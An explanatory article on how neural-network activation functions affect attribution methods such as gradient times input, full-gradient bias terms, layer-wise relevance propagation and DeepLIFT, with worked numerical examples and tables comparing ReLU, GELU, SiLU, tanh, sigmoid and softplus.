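# How Activation Functions Affect Attribution in Neural Networks, and Which Decompositions Hold for All of Them

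## What it means to split a network's output into contributions

In machine learning, attribution means splitting one output of a neural network into contributions from its inputs or internal parts. For example, an image classifier takes in many thousands of pixel values and returns a score for "dog", and an attribution method assigns each pixel a share of that score. Engineers use these shares to check whether a model relies on the animal or on the grass behind it, and a doctor could use them to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis. For many methods, whether the shares add up to the score depends on the network's activation function, the curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input.

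A neural network alternates between linear and nonlinear steps. A linear step multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. The network then applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the result. Without activation functions, a stack of linear steps would be equivalent to a single linear step and could not approximate a complicated function, as the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out.

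### Why a sum splits and a curve does not

Suppose a linear step computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Input x₁ contributes w₁x₁, input x₂ contributes w₂x₂, and the bias b belongs to neither. Raising x₁ by one raises y by w₁, whatever the value of x₂. Setting x₁ to zero removes exactly its contribution, w₁x₁, from y. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect these products of coefficient and value when they debug linear models.

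When a neuron applies a nonlinearity f to the sum of its inputs, each input's contribution can depend on the order in which the inputs are added. Suppose a neuron adds 3 and −2, with both weights equal to 1 and no bias, and f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sum is 1, so the output is also 1. If we start from zero and add 3 first, the output rises from 0 to 3, and adding −2 lowers it to 1. The contributions are then 3 and −2, as in the linear case. If we add −2 first, the output stays at 0, and adding 3 raises it to 1, so 3 contributes 1 and −2 contributes 0. Both splits add up to the output, and nothing in the neuron favours either. They differ because the slope of f varies, so an input's effect depends on the sum it is added to. If f were linear, its slope would be constant and both orders would give the same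 split.

### The nonlinearities

Six common functions take a single number z. The last column gives their output for the neuron above, whose sum is 1.

| Name | Formula | Value at z = 0 | Piecewise linear? | Value at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | yes | 1 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 0 | no | 0.841 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + exp(−z)) | 0 | no | 0.731 |
| tanh | (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z)) | 0 | no | 0.762 |
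| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) | 0.5 | no | 0.731 |
| softplus | ln(1 + exp(z)) | 0.693 | no | 1.313 |

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls at or below z.

Two properties in the table matter for attribution: the function's value at zero and whether it is piecewise linear. ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh are zero at zero, so a neuron with no input and no bias has no output, and there is no remainder to assign. Sigmoid and softplus return 0.5 and 0.693 for an input of zero. ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, while the other five functions curve. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that the graph of ReLU therefore looks the same at every scale. Tanh stays close to z for small z and flattens towards 1 or −1 once z is well beyond 1 in size, so its graph looks different at different scales.

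ReLU was the standard choice in the image networks of the 2010s, such as AlexNet and ResNet. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) is common in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives it as the average result of multiplying the input z by one with probability Φ(z) and by zero otherwise. The paper also named the SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), which others call swish. Large language models often use SiLU inside a SwiGLU layer, which multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of the input by a second linear function of the input. Sigmoid and tanh occur mostly in older recurrent networks, though sigmoid is also used at the end of networks that output a probability. Softplus is a smoothed ReLU, and it is a useful test case in attribution research because it does not pass through the origin.

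ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply z by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. ReLU's gate is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, GELU's is Φ(z), and SiLU's is the sigmoid of z. SiLU and sigmoid both return 0.731 in the example because the sum z is 1, and multiplying the sigmoid by 1 doesn't change it. The gates of GELU and SiLU are never exactly 0, so GELU(−2) is −0.046 and SiLU(−2) is −0.238, while ReLU(−2) is 0.

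Unlike all of these, softmax takes a list of numbers instead of one. It replaces each entry zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the results are positive and sum to 1. Softmax is not piecewise linear, and it is not zero at zero, since it turns a list of n zeros into n copies of 1/n. Every output also depends on every input. Applied to 3 and −2, softmax gives 0.993 and 0.007, and replacing −2 with 0 lowers the output for 3 to 0.953. Transformers use softmax inside attention, and again at the end to turn scores into probabilities.

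### The other parts of a transformer

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + h(x) instead of h(x). Engineers introduced it because very deep networks were hard to train without it. Every layer in a transformer has one, so the vector passed from layer to layer is a running sum, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original embedding (the vector that represents a token, which is a word or word fragment) plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream is a convenient place to start an attribution because a sum splits unambiguously into its terms. The layer outputs themselves don't split as easily, because each h(x) depends on x through nonlinearities.

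Layer normalisation keeps vectors at a standard size. It subtracts the vector's mean μ from each entry, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The operation is nonlinear because it divides by σ, which is computed from the vector itself. For example, without the learned scale and shift, the vector (3, −2), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2.5, becomes (1, −1), and so does (30, −20). Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

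An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a score for the current token and each earlier token by taking the dot product of a linear function of the current token's vector and a linear function of the other token's vector, which for the current token's own score is the same vector. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds it to the residual stream of the current token. The head would be linear if the attention weights were constants, but they are gates because they depend on the same vectors they multiply. The other main component, the feed-forward layer, applies a linear step, then a nonlinearity such as GELU to each resulting number, then another linear step.

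### Completeness, baseline and relevance

Measuring how much an input contributed requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this requirement to the way people assign blame: when people call something a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. For a network, a baseline represents that absence. It is a reference input against which the method measures contributions, usually a black image or a vector of zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average input, samples from the training data, and custom references such as a blurred copy of the image.

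Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. For a function F, an input x, a baseline x′ and attributions a₁ to aₙ, it requires

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

For the neuron that adds 3 and −2, a baseline of zero leaves the whole output to distribute under ReLU (1), GELU (0.841), SiLU (0.731) and tanh (0.762). Sigmoid and softplus are not zero at the baseline, so only 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 remains to distribute under sigmoid and 1.313 − 0.693 = 0.620 under softplus. A method that claims to divide up the whole output of a sigmoid neuron also has to assign the other 0.5 to something. Biases create the same difficulty in any network, because they produce output even when the input is zero.

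*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network using a chosen rule for each operation. A unit's relevance is its share of the score at its layer. LRP aims for the relevances in every layer, not just the input layer, to sum to the output score. This layer-by-layer form of completeness is called conservation.

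Completeness fixes only the total of the contributions. For the ReLU neuron, contributions of 3 and −2 satisfy it, as do 1 and 0, or 1,000 and −999. A method that satisfies completeness therefore still needs a justification for how it divides the total.

### Three questions a contribution may answer

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. These terms cover three different questions: how to account for the value the network returned, how a small change in an input would affect that value, and what would happen if the input were absent.

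*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a forecast of capital to distinguish accounting for a total from measuring how it responds to small changes. The forecast is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The first investment accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total, and the second for $10,000. But the next dollar would add more in the second investment, $10 rather than $1.05. In a linear model, removing an input changes the output by the amount that accounting assigns to it, so withdrawing the first investment lowers the total by $105,000.

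A nonlinearity can break that agreement and make the slope useless as a guide to the value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so the input is responsible for the whole difference. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. Gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it, therefore returns zero.

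In the neuron with inputs 3 and −2, both inputs have the same slope because they enter through the same sum. Raising either by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 under ReLU and by about 0.0042 under tanh. Removing one input has a different effect from removing the other, since removing 3 leaves a sum of −2 and removing −2 leaves a sum of 3. The effect of each removal is the original output minus the new one (rounded here to three places).

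| Nonlinearity | Output | Effect of removing 3 | Effect of removing −2 | Sum of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 0.887 | −2.155 | −1.268 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.969 | −2.127 | −1.157 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 1.726 | −0.233 | 1.492 |
| sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.612 | −0.222 | 0.390 |
| softplus | 1.313 | 1.186 | −1.735 | −0.549 |

The two effects do not add up to the output in any row, or to the output minus its value at zero. Under ReLU, they have the wrong sign. Each figure correctly measures the effect of removing one input while the other stays in place. The figures are not shares of the output because the effect of removing both inputs is not the sum of the effects of removing each.

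No other choice of numbers would fix this. For the ReLU neuron, an attribution that predicted the effect of every possible removal would need a₁ = 1, a₂ = −2 and a₁ + a₂ = 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared, including gradient times input and removal of one input at a time, predict the effect of removing every subset of inputs only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task at hand. One number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs. Ancona and colleagues also show the effect of these interactions in photographs, where covering parts of an image with large grey patches produces a different attribution map from covering it with small ones.

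Each method can therefore meet only some of the demands, and different methods meet different ones. Krishna and colleagues, as cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as the baseline.

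## Gradient times input, and why it is exact for ReLU

For a function F with slope ∂F/∂xᵢ in the direction of input i, gradient times input assigns that input the contribution

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Ancona and colleagues trace the method to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which proposed it to sharpen attribution maps. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields all the slopes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) considers the product often preferable to the slope alone, because it takes the sign and size of the input into account. In a ReLU network without biases, the products add up to the output, which is not obvious from the formula because the output's value does not appear in it.

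### Scaling the input

A function is positively homogeneous if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. ReLU has this property, since max(0, kz) = k · max(0, z) for every positive k, and so does a linear step without a bias. In a network that alternates the two, the factor k carries through every layer, so

F(kx) = k · F(x).

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions turns this into a statement about slopes. Differentiating the right side with respect to k leaves F(x). Differentiating the left side gives, by the chain rule, the sum of each xᵢ times the slope of F in that direction at the point kx. Setting k = 1 then gives

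x₁ · ∂F/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂F/∂xₙ = F(x).

This is completeness with a baseline of zero, because such a network returns 0 for an input of zero. The slopes exist everywhere except where some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

For the neuron that adds 3 and −2, the slope is 1, so the contributions are 3 and −2. Adding 3 first gives the same split, because in that order the sum never enters the flat part of ReLU. Unlike ReLU, GELU does not double when its input doubles. Raising z from 1 to 2 increases GELU from 0.841 to 1.954, a factor of 2.3.

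Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, reach the same result with matrices. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its sum on unchanged or returns zero. A layer of ReLUs therefore acts as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, and a network with L layers of weights W₁ to W_L and final weights w computes

F(x) = wᵀ D_L W_L … D₁ W₁ x.

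The product in front of x is a row vector with one entry per input. A small enough change in x leaves the masks as they are, so this row vector is the gradient.

### Giving each bias its own term

Biases break the scaling property. With a bias of 0.5, the example neuron returns 1.5, and doubling its inputs raises the output to 2.5 instead of 3. Gradient times input still assigns 3 and −2, which leaves 0.5 unexplained.

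Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, restore the sum by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Multiplying the inputs and all the biases by k multiplies every neuron's sum by k, and hence the output too. Euler's theorem then applies to inputs and biases together:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ.

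The example neuron now has contributions of 3, −2 and 0.5. In a deeper network, each bias is weighted by its effect on the final output, so the bias of an inactive neuron contributes nothing.

The formula also gives an exact sum for the flat function from the previous section, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient times input is zero although the output is 1. The outer bias receives 1, and the inner bias and the input receive 0. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know why the output rose from 0 to 1, since only the input changed. Srinivas and Fleuret defend this attribution by arguing that crediting the input instead would make the answer depend on the choice of baseline.

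They also prove that an attribution needs the extra terms to meet two conditions at once. The output must be recoverable from the attribution and the input (completeness), and the attribution must stay the same wherever the network computes the same linear function. A linear function of n inputs has n slopes and a constant, so a map with only n numbers cannot encode all n + 1 values, but the slopes and the bias terms together can.

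Bias terms can be large. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which after training subtracts a stored mean from each signal and divides by a stored standard deviation. The stored mean acts as a bias, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such hidden biases often far exceed the explicit ones. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) applied gradient times input to the activations of successive layers of ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle. The network's "gazelle" score was 18.3, but the sums for many layers were negative, and the biases made up the difference. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the sum for every layer equalled the new score of 20.2.

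Attribution maps from the bias-free network were more accurate, but the best maps of overall importance did not improve, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. The FullGrad maps that Srinivas and Fleuret display are not complete either. To combine the terms into one image, they take absolute values, rescale them and enlarge the maps of deeper layers, so the values no longer add up to the network's output. FullGrad still did better than the methods they compared it with in two tests that removed pixels from images.

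### Why classical image networks qualify

Around almost every input, a ReLU network is affine, meaning it computes Ax + b with a fixed matrix A and vector b, because a small enough change in the input switches no neuron on or off. The set of inputs that share the same A and b is called a linear region. Inside a region the second and higher derivatives are zero, so the first-order term of a Taylor expansion is enough to explain the output, as *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

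Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that the exact sum over inputs and biases holds for any locally affine function and survives both composition and addition. The affine case shows why. Feeding A₁x + b₁ into a second affine step gives

A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = A₂A₁x + A₂b₁ + b₂,

so the input and each bias still have separate terms. Adding two affine functions adds their matrices and their constants. A residual connection is such an addition: if h(x) = Ax + b near the input, the layer computes x + h(x) = (I + A)x + b, where I is the identity matrix.

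Convolution and average pooling are linear steps with a particular pattern of weights, and batch normalisation is affine once its mean and standard deviation are fixed. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of numbers, is piecewise linear. Classical convolutional networks and ReLU residual networks consist of these parts, so the sum is exact for them except on the boundaries between regions. The result does not apply to transformers, even those with ReLU feed-forward layers, because attention and layer normalisation are not locally affine.

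### The error with other activations

A neuron's inputs affect its output only through the sum z, so without a bias their contributions add up to z · f′(z). This equals f(z) for every z only if the derivative of f(z)/z is zero, so the ratio must be constant for positive z and constant for negative z. The graph of f must therefore consist of two straight lines that meet at the origin. ReLU, the absolute value and leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative z, all meet this condition, but no curved activation does.

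GELU and SiLU have the form f(z) = z · g(z), where g is the gate. By the product rule, f′(z) = g(z) + z · g′(z), and multiplying by z gives

z · f′(z) = f(z) + z² · g′(z).

The excess z² · g′(z) appears because z affects the output both as the signal and through the gate, and the gradient includes both effects. ReLU's gate is constant on either side of zero, so its excess is zero.

For GELU, g′(z) is the standard normal density, which is 0.242 at both z = 1 and z = −1. In the example neuron, gradient times input gives 3.250 to the input 3 and −2.167 to the input −2, for a total of 1.083, while the true output is 0.841. With inputs of 2 and −3, which sum to −1, the total is +0.083 and the output is −0.159. The total has the wrong sign because GELU decreases until its minimum near z = −0.75. Its gradient at z = −1 is therefore negative, so the positive input receives negative credit and the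 negative input receives positive credit.

The table compares the six activations. "Gap" is the output minus the total from gradient times input.

| Nonlinearity | Output, z = 1 | Gradient times input | Gap | Output, z = −1 | Gradient times input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 1.083 | −0.242 | −0.159 | 0.083 | −0.242 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.928 | −0.197 | −0.269 | −0.072 | −0.197 |
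| tanh | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.342 | −0.762 | −0.420 | −0.342 |
| sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 0.269 | −0.197 | 0.466 |
| softplus | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0.582 |

With tanh, gradient times input gives too little, and the shortfall grows as the curve flattens. At z = 3, tanh returns 0.995 and gradient times input gives 0.030. At z = 1, sigmoid returns 0.731 and gradient times input gives 0.197. Most of that gap is the 0.5 that sigmoid returns for an input of zero. Subtracting this 0.5 from the output leaves 0.231, which reduces the shortfall to 0.034.

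The errors of GELU and SiLU fade for large z instead. GELU's excess peaks at 0.294 near z = 1.4 and falls to 0.040 at z = 3. This may explain a result from Mehri and colleagues, whose LibraGrad method holds gates constant during the backward pass. When they did not hold the activation's own gate constant in one vision transformer, faithfulness and localisation scores fell by at most 0.4%. They attribute the small effect to neurons mostly operating where the gate is saturated.

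Curvature also limits how far other methods can differ from gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy completeness, assign zero to inputs that never affect the output, and attribute a sum of two models by adding their attributions. For a smooth model, every such method equals the slope times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If the attributions also vary gradually with the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of inputs times the model's largest curvature. For a linear model, the remainder is zero. The bound is very loose for an image with 150,000 input values, so it does not show that the methods agree in practice.

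### Counting the tangent's intercept as a bias

Srinivas and Fleuret extend their decomposition to smooth activations by replacing each curve with its tangent line at the observed sum z:

f(z) = f′(z) · z + c, where c = f(z) − z · f′(z).

They treat the intercept c as an implicit bias. Replacing every activation with its tangent line makes the network affine without changing its output or gradient at this input. The sum is therefore exact again once it includes an extra term for each neuron, equal to c times the slope of the output with respect to that neuron's activation. The gap columns in the table list these intercepts. For the GELU neuron, the contributions 3.250, −2.167 and −0.242 add up to 0.841.

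This works for any differentiable activation, but only because c is defined as whatever remains after the gradient terms. The exact total is therefore not evidence that the inputs received the right shares. In the sigmoid neuron, the activation function receives 0.534 of the 0.731 output. In a tanh neuron at z = 3, it receives 0.965 of the 0.995 output, and the inputs share the remaining 0.030.

An ordinary bias is also a fixed parameter, while c depends on the inputs. Raising the input from 3 to 4 changes GELU's intercept from −0.242 to −0.216. So part of the output that the inputs produced is attributed to the activation function instead of to any input.

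### Small regions and noisy gradients

Even for ReLU, the contributions describe the network only within the current linear region. The distance from an input to the edge of its region is the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all neurons, where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the inputs. For the example neuron, this distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Removing the input 3 goes well past the edge, so the output falls by 1 instead of the 3 that gradient times input assigns.

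In trained networks the regions can be tiny. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) reports measurements from a four-layer ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in its own region, and the median distance from an image to the edge of its region was 0.0006. Training with a penalty on small regions raised the median to 0.0092 at the same accuracy. Ordinary training may also enlarge the regions around the data. Humayun and colleagues, as cited in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), found that regions migrate away from data points towards the decision boundary late in training.

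Small regions matter more when neighbouring ones have different slopes, as they may in deep networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained ReLU networks with a single input and 200 neurons per layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the slope varied like a random walk, so nearby points had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

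Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons, and two inputs share only some of these paths. They assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. Each layer then halves the correlation between the two gradients, so after L layers it is 1/2ᴸ, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. With residual connections alone, the correlation still decays exponentially, but more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ, or to about 0.001 for 24 layers. In residual networks with batch normalisation, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L. They explain that the variance of the layers' outputs grows linearly with depth, so batch normalisation rescales different layers by different amounts.

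The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but it does not always disappear. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to a trained VGG-16 network and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. An attribution based on that gradient is also noisy, even though its total equals the score exactly in every frame once the biases are included. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats shattered gradients as a problem to solve.

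A smoother activation reduces the noise. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how much Gaussian smoothing rounded off the corner of ReLU. Across three image datasets, the gradients contained more fine-grained variation as the activation approached plain ReLU. But with smoothing, the input and bias terms no longer sum exactly to the output. With a Gaussian of standard deviation 1, the smoothed ReLU returns 1.083 at z = 1, while gradient times input gives only 0.841.

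## The ratio rule: replacing the derivative with output divided by input

For a GELU neuron with z = 1, the tangent line has an intercept of −0.242, which is the part of the output that gradient times input leaves unassigned. A line from the origin to the same point on the curve has an intercept of zero. Its slope is f(z)/z, so multiplying by z returns f(z) exactly. The ratio rule uses this slope instead of the derivative in the backward pass. The rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which originally described it as a way to distribute relevance, without reference to slopes.

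### Passing relevance backward

Bach and colleagues define LRP through constraints instead of a single formula. Each neuron divides its relevance into messages to the units that feed it, which must add up to that relevance. A unit's own relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. Any rule that meets these constraints conserves total relevance from layer to layer.

Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's sum. If input i has value xᵢ and weight wᵢ, the neuron's sum is z and its relevance is R, then the input receives

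Rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / z) · R.

Suppose the neuron that adds 3 and −2 is the output and uses GELU. Its sum is 1, so its relevance is GELU(1), or 0.841. The input 3 receives 3/1 of that relevance, or 2.524, and the input −2 receives −2/1 of it, or −1.683. The two add up to 0.841. If an input and the sum have opposite signs, the input's relevance and the neuron's do too.

The activation function f does not appear in the formula. Bach and colleagues point out that once a neuron's relevance is fixed, the split among its inputs is the same for every f, so f matters only through its effect on that relevance. Relevance passes through the nonlinearity unchanged, which is why later papers call this the identity rule. The rule needs no derivative, so it applies even to activation functions with jumps.

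The rule gives a bias a share, like any other term in the sum. If z includes a bias b, the inputs together receive R · (1 − b/z) and the bias receives the rest. For the ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.5, the inputs receive 3 and −2 and the bias receives 0.5, the same split as in the previous section. Bach and colleagues suggest that users who want the inputs to account for all of R can spread the bias's share over them.

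A small sum causes more trouble, because z is in the denominator. With inputs of 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and the inputs receive 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule limits these factors by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z)) · R.

With ε = 0.01, the factors fall to 150 and −149.5. But they add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half the relevance is lost. In a neuron with z = 1, the same ε removes only 1% of the relevance.

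### The same rule as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the epsilon rule, or epsilon-LRP, is gradient times input with one change: f(z)/z replaces f′(z) at every nonlinearity. The proof assumes that ε is small enough to ignore. It starts at the output and repeats one step per layer. Suppose a neuron's relevance is its activation f(z) times some factor c, which at the output is 1. The message to input i is then

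(wᵢxᵢ / z) · f(z) · c = xᵢ · [wᵢ · (f(z)/z) · c].

Ordinary backpropagation would compute the same bracketed expression, but with f′(z) in the middle. Adding up the messages a unit receives gives its activation times a new factor, so the same argument applies one layer down. A programmer can therefore compute epsilon-LRP by overriding the activation function's derivative, which takes a few lines of code, and running the usual backward pass.

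The second method they rewrote in this way is DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT first runs a baseline input through the network and records the sum z̄ and the activation f(z̄) of every neuron. It then explains how far each activation has moved from its recorded value. For nonlinearities, its Rescale rule uses the slope of the line between the two points:

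(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄).

If z is very close to z̄, the method instead uses the derivative, which is the limit of this slope. For any activation function, the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Biases receive no attribution because they are the same in both runs and cancel.

This makes a difference even in ReLU networks. When the input to a single ReLU neuron with a bias of −10 rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises from 0 to 0.1. Under both gradient times input and the ratio rule, the attributions jump from zero to 10.1 for the input and −10 for the bias. Rescale with a zero baseline gives the input 0.1. For the flat function of the previous sections, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Rescale gives the input the whole rise from 0 to 1.

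A third proposition by Ancona and colleagues states when the methods coincide:

- Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input if all nonlinearities are ReLUs.
- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0.

The first part holds because ReLU's ratio and derivative are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. Switching from gradient times input to the ratio rule therefore doesn't reduce the gradient noise in deep ReLU networks. The second part holds because, in the networks it covers, a zero input makes every neuron's sum and activation zero, so the Rescale slope becomes f(z)/z.

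### Why the function must pass through the origin

If f(0) = 0, then f(z)/z is the average slope of f between 0 and z. As z goes to 0, the ratio approaches the slope at 0, so it stays bounded even without ε. The large factors in the LRP formula are harmless in this case, because a neuron with a tiny sum also has a tiny activation and so has little relevance to pass on. If f(0) is not zero, a neuron with a tiny sum still has a substantial activation, and dividing it by z gives a large ratio. At z = 0.01, sigmoid returns 0.502, so the ratio is about 50.

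The table applies the ratio rule to the example neuron and to a second neuron with inputs 3 and −2.99.

| Nonlinearity | f(0) | Ratio, z = 1 | Credit to 3 | Credit to −2 | Ratio, z = 0.01 | Credit to 3 | Credit to −2.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2.99 |
| GELU | 0 | 0.841 | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0.504 | 1.512 | −1.507 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.731 | 2.193 | −1.462 | 0.502 | 1.507 | −1.502 |
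| tanh | 0 | 0.762 | 2.285 | −1.523 | 1.000 | 3.000 | −2.990 |
| sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.731 | 2.193 | −1.462 | 50.2 | 150.7 | −150.2 |
| softplus | 0.693 | 1.313 | 3.940 | −2.627 | 69.8 | 209.4 | −208.7 |

In every row, including those for sigmoid and softplus, the credits add up to the neuron's output, because (f(z)/z) · z equals f(z) for any function as long as z is not zero. But sigmoid returns 0.5 even without any input, and the ratio rule distributes this 0.5 among inputs that did not produce it. The credits are also unstable when z is near zero. If the second input changes from −2.99 to −3.01, the sum changes from 0.01 to −0.01 and the credit to the input 3 jumps from 150.7 to −149.3, although the output hardly changes.

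Rescale avoids this by subtracting the baseline activation before dividing. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01 with a zero baseline, Rescale's slope is 0.25, and the inputs receive 0.750 and −0.747. Together they account for the 0.002 by which the output exceeds its baseline value of 0.5.

The ratio rule can also give a stronger input less credit when the sigmoid is the network's final step. Suppose the sigmoid receives the sum of two inputs with a baseline of zero. Inputs of 50 and 0 get contributions of 0.5 and 0, but inputs of 100 and 100 get only 0.25 each, because the output cannot exceed 1 and the two inputs split the same total of 0.5. *Learning Important Features* recommends explaining the sum that enters a final sigmoid or softmax instead of the probability that comes out.

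### A comparison across four activations

Ancona and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and a small convolutional network, each in ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus versions. The versions were about equally accurate (97.9% to 98.1% for the fully connected network and 98.6% to 99.1% for the convolutional one), so differences between their attributions are unlikely to come from one version having learned the task badly.

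The test measures a property they call Sensitivity-n. An attribution method has this property if, for every set of n inputs, the attributions add up to the change in the output when those inputs are set to zero. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where n is the total number of inputs. No method they compared has the property for every n in a nonlinear network, so they measured how close each one came. For each image and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the output. They then averaged the correlations over about 1,000 images for each n, from 1 to about 80% of the pixels.

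With ReLU, epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input, as it must. With sigmoid and softplus, it failed to produce meaningful attributions and concentrated the credit on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspect that the exploding ratio is the cause, though they did not test this separately. DeepLIFT's results support their explanation. DeepLIFT also replaces the derivative with a slope between two points, but it subtracts the baseline activation, and its attributions stayed close to those of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

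They report no such breakdown for tanh, which passes through the origin. In the fully connected tanh network, gradient times input approximated the effect of removing one pixel at a time more closely than the other gradient-based methods did, even though its attributions do not sum to the correct total for tanh. An exact total therefore did not guarantee the best prediction of single removals.

The pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey instead of erasing it. The networks were also small, and none used GELU or SiLU.

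### GELU and SiLU as signal times gate

GELU and SiLU multiply z by a gate g(z), so their ratio f(z)/z is the gate itself. Applying the ratio rule is the same as recording the gate's value during the forward pass and treating it as a constant during the backward pass. The neuron then computes

f(z) = z · [g(z)] with the bracket held constant,

which is linear in z. Its derivative is g(z), so the excess z² · g′(z) that made gradient times input inexact disappears. No division takes place, and hence there is no need for ε.

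The gates of GELU and SiLU are always positive, so the attributions also have the correct signs. For inputs of 2 and −3, where gradient times input had the wrong sign for GELU, the gate is 0.159. Freezing the gate gives attributions of 0.317 and −0.476, which add up to the output of −0.159.

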